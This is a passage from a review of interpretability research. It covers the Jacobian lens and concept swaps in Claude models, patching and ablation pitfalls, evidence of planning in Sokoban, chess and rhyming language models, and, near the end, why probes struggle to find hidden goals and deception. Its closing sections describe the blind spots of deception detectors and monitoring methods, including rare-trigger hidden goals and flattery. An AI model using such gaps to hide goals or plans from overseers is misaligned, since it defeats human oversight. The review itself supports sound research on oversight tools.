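Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known hidden steps. The Jacobian lens recovered the steps best on all six. On two-hop questions, where the model must work out one fact to reach another, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing those of the other lenses. But the tuned lens predicted the next token best and the Jacobian lens worst, so the directions that best predicted the output were not those that affected it most.

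### Where the J-space has content

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so any activation can be written as a combination of them. The *J-space* is therefore limited to activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when combined with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such combination to it.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this part accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. This low share is a finding about the model rather than a consequence of how the directions were chosen, because directions chosen this way can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, according to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*.

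The lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the model. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through, it shows concepts that often persist from one word to the next. In the last few layers, it shows the token the model is about to produce. Several statistics place the borders between these stages at about the same depths, but all of them come from the lens itself.

One experiment that didn't use the lens provides more independent evidence for the first border. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", gradually changed the proportions, and measured how the whole activation changed. In early layers, it moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and switched sharply to the other when the blend passed a threshold, so something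 does seem to change at that depth.

### Swapping one concept for another

The lens is built from causal effects, but what it shows on a particular prompt is still only a correlation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule that out, the researchers exchange two concepts inside the model. If an activation contains an amount a of the vector v for "spider" and an amount b of the vector w for "ant", the new activation is

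h′ = h + (b − a)v + (a − b)w.

Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. After the swap, it answers 6. (Swapping a planned rhyme also changes the words that lead up to it.)

Such examples don't show that the J-space is special, because directions outside it might work just as well. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues first represented each concept without using the lens. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. For this, they recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. For two-hop questions, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied the same hidden step in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the hidden steps.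 They split each result into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped these separately:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-hop question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

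The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming test and roughly 10–15% in the two-hop test. In the naming test, the researchers scaled every change to the same size, so a smaller change cannot explain why the remainder failed.

Most of the remainder's influence passes back through the J-space, because later layers can compute the concept from the remainder and write it there. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the remainder's effect almost disappeared (last row).

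This is strong evidence that the information readable from a model's activations can differ from what the model uses. A simple probe might find a direction like this difference between average activations, but only a small part of it had much influence on these answers.

Another possible explanation is that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8", so swapping the animal also swaps the answer. In that case, swapping the animal should work at the same depth as swapping the answer directly. But swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal as an intermediate step before it has the answer.

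But the swaps often failed. With randomly chosen replacements, they changed the answer on 70% of 50 two-hop questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a broader test, the researchers made the same swap in questions that used a concept in different ways. Exchanging France for China, for example, should change the capital, the language and the continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when it was twice as strong. Failures were most common where the original concept was weak in the lens, as with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

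### Readable in four tasks, used in two

The clearest separation of reading from use comes from a test with short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, the model had one of four tasks:

| Task | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|
| Name the language | Says French |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it | Changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
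| Continue the passage | Still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still detects an inserted French sentence |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. The swap changed nearly every answer in the first two tasks and had little effect on the other two. Someone who only read the activations could not have told which tasks depended on the word "Spanish" in the J-space.

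Gurnee and colleagues made this swap only at the positions of the question, so the model could still have picked up the language from the unchanged passage when it continued the text. A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. The model read text with lines of roughly equal length, and the researchers replaced its representations of line lengths in the forties with those of lengths in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 65 instead of 46. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered S instead of F. But when it continued the text, it broke the lines where it had before. Numbers hardly appeared in the lens during that task, although the model must have tracked the length somehow.

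Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output, had a similarly selective effect. Removing them over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy to almost zero on two-hop questions but left it nearly unchanged on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

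### A global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in *global workspace theory*, a theory of how information becomes conscious in people. In this theory, many specialised brain systems work in parallel without awareness, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can access. Dehaene and Naccache attribute the workspace to neurons with long connections, which are densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. If the comparison holds, the J-space performs some of the functions of these regions, which are part of association cortex.

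Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels in the J-space's limited capacity and in the many ways the model can use one concept. At their suggestion, Anthropic also tested whether the J-space helps a model avoid an obvious response. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers did not impair the model's ability to name France, but when told to name a different country, it failed to avoid France about five times as often. Removing the vector from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Dehaene and Naccache liken the early effect to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing habitual responses.

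The original theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in units that also carry the model's other information. Recording those units one at a time would not reveal it. Dehaene and Naccache suggest checking large prefrontal recordings for the same kind of overlapping code, though they think brains probably evolved dedicated cells. The brain's workspace also sustains its contents through recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks.

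Capacity is harder to compare between the model and human working memory. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, against three or four items in working memory, but many of the vectors describe the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any layer.

Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness, consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive, and Nanda offers no strong opinion on it. The swap results don't depend on the comparison to a global workspace.

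### What the lens can miss

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly represent concepts that need several tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To represent such concepts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from passages that lead up to a given word, then adjusted for how activations normally vary. This recovered both words. Using the method to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the method is correlational and has some of the tuned lens's faults.

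A list of tokens also leaves out how concepts relate to one another. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) points out that the lens gives roughly the same top concepts whether a sentence describes a person performing an action or receiving it. A reader who sees "threat", "user" and "model" can't tell who is threatening whom.

Because the lens is designed to detect what the model might put into words, it is bound to find representations linked to words. The line-length experiment shows that a model can compute with information that never appears in the lens's output. A plan that affects only distant text might also appear only faintly, since Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the lens mainly reflects effects on a few positions a short distance ahead.

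The early layers may look empty partly because of an error in the method. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a variant that holds some nonlinear parts of the network constant while calculating the derivatives, so that fewer errors build up on the way back from the last layer. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the variant found "Japan" at layer 2, while the original lens found it at layer 14. In most models, removing the variant's directions from the first half of the layers also reduced accuracy on two-hop questions more than removing the original lens's directions did, so the early content affected the answers. The variant did not improve readability in the smallest models. In larger ones, verbal concepts seem to influence the answer well before the band of layers that Gurnee and colleagues identified in Claude.

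The text used to fit a lens can affect the result too. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text indicate different languages for the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues had found English words in the lens while Claude answered a question in Chinese. Swapping those words changed the Chinese answer, which is better evidence that the model used them than their appearance in the lens.

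### Tests on open models

Anthropic's main experiments used its own closed models, but the code it released works on other models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* lets anyone inspect several open models, and shows "spiders" as the top entry when a Qwen model answers the question about legs. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that concept swaps also redirect multi-step answers in models that process images.

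The most informative replication is by Nanda and two junior colleagues, who built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 passages. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words. Swaps only weakly affected the model's reports, and the bands of layers were less distinct than in Claude. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model.

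Their two-hop result also calls for some caution. Swapping the hidden step changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked at least as well. Nanda suggests that their questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. The timing test is evidence against that explanation in Claude, but the evidence for a separate hidden step is weaker in Qwen.

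*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens in all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 model and in 22 of 23 layers in the next size up. This is a weak test because it scored the lenses on predicting upcoming tokens, and the Jacobian lens is the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token in Claude. GPT-2 may also be too small to do much silent reasoning.

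Nanda's team also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens after Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Strongly subtracting the tokens' vectors made the model miss more puns and rhymes, but removing them had little effect. The tokens might help the model interpret such sentences, or the strong subtraction might have disrupted something else.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

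Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, from May 2026, are not limited to one token per concept. They turn an activation into a written description and try to rebuild the activation from the text alone. A description can include phrases and relationships, such as who is threatening whom. Gurnee and colleagues note that these methods need much more compute than the lens and may produce claims that have no basis in the activation.

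The reconstruction is a built-in check, because a description that leads to an accurate copy must contain information about the original. But it doesn't show that every sentence in the description is true or that the model uses what the text describes. Since the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the variance, a description could omit it and still account for over 90% of the variance. The description can therefore miss the same weak but important signals as PCA or a sparse autoencoder.

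A second check is to compare the results with those of another method. Nanda regards agreement between the autoencoders and the Jacobian lens about whether a model recognises a test as some support for both, but he thinks both rely on the structure of the model's embeddings and so could make some of the same mistakes. Anthropic also used the autoencoders' descriptions as the correct answers when judging other auditing tools, and Nanda was not confident enough in the autoencoders to accept that.

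### When later layers repair the damage

A network can make up for a missing component within a single pass, without learning, whereas the monkeys with a silenced parietal area took hundreds of trials to recover. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed them, other heads that had contributed little took over much of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers, even though the model had not been trained with parts switched off at random.

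Some of this repair happens because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before the output step. Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction of "Mary", and everything else adds 8 at right angles to it. The total length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so rescaling to length 1 gives "Mary" a score of 0.6. Without one of the heads, the length falls to √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.5 and the score is 0.35. If the length had stayed at 10, the score would have been 0.3. Rescaling therefore restores about a sixth of the loss, even though no other component changed its output.

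Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because later components may compensate for its removal. Researchers can correct for this by measuring what the component adds directly to the output before they remove it, or by holding later components at their original values. Gurnee and colleagues used the second approach when they held the J-space fixed. Neither correction is enough by itself, because the first misses the component's effects through later layers, and the second blocks those effects along with the compensation.

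### Patching a direction the model doesn't use

Patching can also make a direction look important when the network doesn't use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this happens when researchers search for a direction that changes the output when patched.

A small example has three units. Units x and z both hold the answer to a question, as 1 for yes and −1 for no. Unit y is always 0 in normal use. The output is

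z + 2y,

so the network ignores x and would respond to y if it were ever active. Now copy activity from a "yes" run into a "no" run, leaving z alone:

| What the researcher patches | x | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (no) |
| Unit x | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (no) |
| Unit y | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (no) |
| The direction halfway between x and y | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 (yes) |

Patching can mislead even in a small network that computes its answer from a single unit, z. Suppose the network also has a unit x that correlates with the answer but doesn't influence it, and a unit y that can influence the answer but is normally always off. Patching x or y alone from a "yes" run into a "no" run does nothing, but patching the diagonal direction between them reverses the answer. Because x differs between the two runs, they differ by the vector (1, 1) along that direction, and adding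 this vector to the "no" run switches on y. Someone who tested only the diagonal would wrongly conclude that the network uses it to carry the answer.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al.*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion would also exclude some good explanations, and that the examples from real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Even so, the three-unit network shows that a successful patch isn't enough evidence by itself. Researchers should also patch the parts of a direction separately and check that the patched activity resembles activity that occurs naturally.

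The Jacobian lens offers some protection. In the example, the derivative of the output with respect to x is zero, so a direction built from derivatives would leave x out. It would include y, but y is 0 in both runs, so copying it would change nothing. In a real model, the average over 1,000 passages is imperfect, and a double-strength swap doubles its errors. Nanda expects these errors to matter more for interventions than for reading.

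### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even when an intervention works as intended, more than one explanation may fit the result. For example, a network could compute b XOR c in both of the ways described earlier, using units for "b but not c", "c but not b", "b or c" and "b and c". It adds the first three, subtracts the fourth, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5. The total is 2 when exactly one of b and c is 1, and 0 otherwise. If a researcher removes either the first two units or the last two, the total is 1 or 0 instead, and every answer is still right. The remaining pair then looks like a complete circuit, even though the two pairs compute the answer differently.

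Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one fitted, and a single algorithm could match different sets of activations. Nobody can check every circuit in a larger network, but larger networks have far more possible circuits, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear.

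*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves a more general result. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers choose a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They change a variable, translate it back into an activation, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the rule can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions, any network can pass the test for any algorithm. On the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues got perfect test scores from language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

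This is possible because an activation usually determines the whole input. A powerful enough translation can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and choose an activation that leads to the required output. Probes have a similar problem when they learn the task instead of reading the network, and researchers usually respond to both problems by allowing only linear maps. This restriction makes the intervention test meaningful, but it assumes that the network stores its variables as directions.

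The J-space experiments are less prone to this kind of error than a search for the best-fitting translation would be. The J-lens vectors come from ordinary text, and the researchers don't refit them for each question, so the same vector for "France" has to work in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. It works in several of them, which is hard to explain as an accident of fitting but doesn't rule out a second circuit that does the same job outside the J-space.

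Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a network. Either pair of XOR units is good enough for that. But to find out where a computation takes place, researchers need to choose between circuits, and in a larger network two circuits that pass the same test could lie in different layers.

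## Where do trained networks plan, and how was it found?

The claim that planning happens in the middle layers is easiest to test on plans that researchers can recognise, such as a route through a puzzle, a future chess move or the rhyme at the end of a line. For each of these kinds of plan, interventions have confirmed that some networks use it. In transformers, these plans were mostly in the middle layers, and simple probes could often decode them. But probes also found the coming rhyme in models that did not use it where the probes found it.

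### A test for planning

A network plans if it represents a future action or outcome and this representation changes what it does now. (A goal is more general, because one goal can lead to many plans.) *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits this into two conditions for language models. In *forward planning*, a representation causes the model to produce a particular word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word.

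Forward planning alone is a weak condition, because a model can meet it without the planned word affecting any word before it. Suppose a model that has read "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin", and ablating this representation stops it from writing "Austin" after "is". The model would still have written "is" without the representation.

A probe can't establish either condition, because the present input may already determine the future action. For example, a robot might start in a corridor whose floor is all red or all blue, with equal probability. At the far end, it turns left if the floor beneath it is red and right if it is blue. A probe on the robot's starting activations can detect the colour and so predict the turn perfectly. But setting those activations to "red" doesn't change the turn, because the robot's camera reads the floor again at the far end.

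Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap when models wrote stories. They gave each model the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) They then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models they patched, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original one usually stayed. The information at that position therefore had little control over the choice, though a plan could have survived at other positions in the prompt, which the patch left unchanged.

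### Routes in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The network has three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 grid.

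The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. If neither would happen again, the correct label was "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations for its own square. As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the raw board. The probes on activations did far better in all three layers, with little difference between layers. The network had therefore worked out routes that a simple probe couldn't find from the board.

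To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and its direction for the first step of the longer route at the appropriate square. Then they counted how often the network solved the level by the longer route, and repeated the test with random directions of similar size:

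| Route changed | Directions added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From the probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's | Random | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's | Random | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The effects of the random directions varied widely, so their averages are rough, and the evidence is weakest for box routes in layer 1. Elsewhere, the probe's directions worked much better than random ones. In the paper's examples, the route the probes decoded also switched to the longer one, as expected if the intervention changed the plan and not just the next move.

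Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard for planning, which also requires the network to evaluate its plans. Their evidence that it does so is mostly examples in which the decoded route ran into an obstacle and then changed. They also made the network stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and the decoded plan came to match the network's later actions more closely. During training, plans became decodable at about the same time as the network began to solve more levels when given extra computation. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

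*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested probes on a network of the same design. Intervening with the probe for future box movements had the strongest effect. The paper is more cautious about search. The network sometimes revised its plan, but the researchers found no sign that it held several plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), traced the plan to particular channels, each of which is one number in every square's list. Researchers can now read the plan from those channels without training a probe.

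### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started with interventions instead. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a separate program for searching through possible moves. They removed the search program, leaving only the network, a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in a single pass. The transformer has one position for each square of the board, much as a language model has one for each token.

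The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each had a known best line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They made a small change to each board, chosen to have a large effect on the stronger network's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network. They patched activations from the altered board into the stronger network's run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

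In early layers, patching mattered most on the altered square, and in late layers on the square where the first move would land. In the layers between, the square where the third move would land became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%.

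An attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Deleting this connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues then designed a probe with the same mathematical form as that head. Applied after layer 12, the probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The researchers used the results of their interventions to decide where to probe and what kind of probe to use.

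The selection of puzzles limits how far the result extends. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering, probably because difficult puzzles often involve sacrifices. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. The experiments also followed only one line of play, so they don't show whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

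A network may find a good plan but play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that learned priors override look-ahead on these puzzles, rather than look-ahead failing. Someone who decoded the network's plan in such a position could therefore predict the wrong move.

### Planned rhymes in Claude

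Chess and Sokoban reward looking ahead, but a language model learns mainly to predict the next token. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found the first causal evidence that a language model plans, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes their study and builds on it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

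Researchers examined Haiku with a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the output of MLP layers from their input, using a few features at a time, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line no longer included the comparison with a starving animal, so the planned word had shaped the whole line.

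In 25 other poems, the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, injecting "green" worked at the line break but not at the other positions they tried. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may not have captured the plan.

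The Jacobian lens, which reads a middle-layer activation by its average effect on later words, revealed a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" as the second line began, and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for "fight" with the one for "light" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

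The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence of backward planning because it comes before the planned word, but it comes only one word before, so this example shows less preparation than the line about the rabbit. The researchers also made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show that the plan was stored at the line break, even though the lens could read it there. This is also a single couplet, with no success rate over many poems.

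### A readable rhyme that most models ignore

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether open models also keep a plan at the line break. They trained linear probes on 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights to predict the rhyming word each model would write, on average about eight tokens later. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better in ordinary text than guesses based on token frequency, but they did much better in couplets.

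The probes also did better at the line break than at the next token, even though the next token is closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma 3 family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the advantage was clear only in the largest models. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that large models plan their rhymes at the line break.

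Ma and Rui then used patching. They ran a model on pairs of lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The results for patching all layers at once include:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
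|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme until about layer 30 of 62. After that, the line break controlled it, with the strongest effect (63%) at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, but patching the path through all five recovered about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. These figures come from only five pairs of lines, and the 95% interval for the 63% effect is 48% to 78%.

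In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the copy of the rhyme at the line break seems not to have affected the output. Patching the last word changed the output to match it in late layers as well as early ones, even though by the late layers the original rhyme could already be read from the line break. This is evidence against another explanation for a failed patch at the line break, that a second copy of the rhyme elsewhere hid the patch's effect. A second brain area can hide the effect of silencing the first in much the same way.

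Hanna and Ameisen's transcoder study of Qwen3 models suggests that the model instead starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line end become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which supplies the rhyming sound. Like the robot at the corner, the model gets the information when it needs it. This may also be why Nanda's team could not reproduce the lens's poetry result in another Qwen model.

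### Does planning grow with model size?

Planning improves most clearly with model size when the plan is very short. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model has to take account of "accountant" before writing it. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models did better, and the 14B model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

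In the models that succeeded, features for the planned noun activated other features that promoted the right article. Setting the noun features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five helped on sentences they had got wrong. This worked in the 4B and 8B models too, so they had a weak version of the same mechanism. The interventions did much less when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so most of the noun features' effect on "an" went through the others.

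A similar test used subtraction. After a text in which four of five dogs leave, a model should write "there is" because one dog remains. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number, but they didn't use it in time to choose the verb.

Rhymes require a longer plan, and the results conflict. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they added this vector at the end of the first line:

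v = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ain" lines − average activation for "-ick" lines)

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because changing what a model represents at "sick" is much like changing the word it has read. The model could still choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line.

Maar and colleagues' better test checks whether the earlier words of a couplet's second line make its rhyme more likely. They took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and the couplet's first line, and asked the model to finish the line again. Without the first line, the model had no reason to rhyme. All 23 models still produced words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering, the models produced words from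 the new rhyme family at close to the normal rate, so the subject of the first line can't explain the result. Scores were generally higher in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins in models with a billion weights or fewer.

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets, even in the 14B model. Steering changed the rhyming sound about 40% of the time in the 8B and 14B models. But when they kept steering and asked for only the final word, the model produced the new rhyme equally often after the steered line and after the original one, so the earlier words in the steered line apparently did not prepare for the new rhyme.

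Maar and colleagues' test could detect slight preparation that Hanna and Ameisen's could miss. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, steering was already pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed that pressure. Features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night", did appear, but only in a small minority of Qwen couplets. The models may therefore prepare the last phrase of a line without planning the whole line.

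Size alone doesn't explain which models plan at the line break either. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't rely on planning there, but Gemma 3 27B does, and Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also works well in Gemma 2 9B. Nobody has identified what these Gemma models have in common that the others lack. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to reward planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have got it wrong. Reinforcement learning may reward planning more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

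### Plans in the middle, and plans with names

In the transformers, the plans that passed causal tests lay between the layers dominated by the input and those dominated by the output. The chess network's planned move mattered most about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and Gemma's planned rhyme took effect at the line break, about halfway through the layers. The Sokoban network is an exception, since probes and interventions worked in all three of its layers. Those layers also run repeatedly, so a later layer's result can influence an earlier layer on the next round.

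The definition of planning partly leads us to expect plans in the middle layers, because a network has to compute a plan from its input before the plan can affect its output. The same is true of any intermediate result, such as the animal in the question about spiders. The experiments therefore support the claim that plans are in the middle layers, but they don't show that this location is specific to planning. The position along the input was more specific, at a single line break or one square out of 64.

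Correlational methods could detect these plans. In Sokoban, probes found them first and interventions confirmed the finding. In chess, a probe could read the future move once patching had shown where to look. The main error was a false positive, when probes at the line break suggested planning in models that didn't use the information there. For these tasks, probes could read the middle layers well enough, but it was hard to tell which of the information they read was used by the model.

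However, researchers could name the content of every plan before they looked for it. The Sokoban labels were directions on a grid, and the chess puzzles came with a best line of play. Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that the network failed because they wouldn't have known which moves to look for. The transcoder needed no labels, but Lindsey and colleagues used it on a couplet, where it's easy to guess that the plan concerns the last word. With the Jacobian lens, researchers can directly name only plans that fit in one token. A plan to gradually steer a conversation toward some subject has no square, move or rhyming word to serve as a label, and these studies don't estimate how many such plans their methods would miss.

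## Can correlational methods find goals and deception?

A goal is harder to recognise than a planned chess move or rhyme, and a model that deceives people may show no outward sign of its goal. Correlational methods have found signs of both goals and deception in middle layers, but almost entirely in models whose goals or misbehaviour researchers already knew about. Detectors trained on one kind of lie also often fail on another.

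### Why a goal is hard to label

Anyone who knows the language can label a sentence's tense for a probe, but a researcher can't label a model's goal without already knowing it, and that goal is usually what the probe was meant to find.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain the problem in terms of beliefs, desires and actions, where knowing two often lets us work out the third. An animal probably wants food, safety or a mate, so its actions reveal a lot about its beliefs. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and many combinations fit the same actions. For example, a chatbot that praises a bad poem might be trying to please the writer, or it might represent the poem as good. Anyone who labels the transcript "flattery" has to choose the first explanation over the second.

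A goal may also affect behaviour only in rare situations. If a model acts on a hidden goal in one in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including an example. Researchers can create such situations deliberately, but only if they can guess what triggers the behaviour.

Two goals can also lead to the same actions in all the available data. If training always gives the highest score to the reply that helps the user most, then "help the user" and "earn a high score" favour the same replies. A probe trained on labels for one goal would be identical to one trained on labels for the other. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because telling the goals apart requires situations where they conflict.

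### Patterns that the model doesn't use

PCA and sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they study one layer's activations in isolation. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that such methods tend to find patterns in the recorded numbers ("features of the activations") instead of the variables that the model's computations use ("features of the model").

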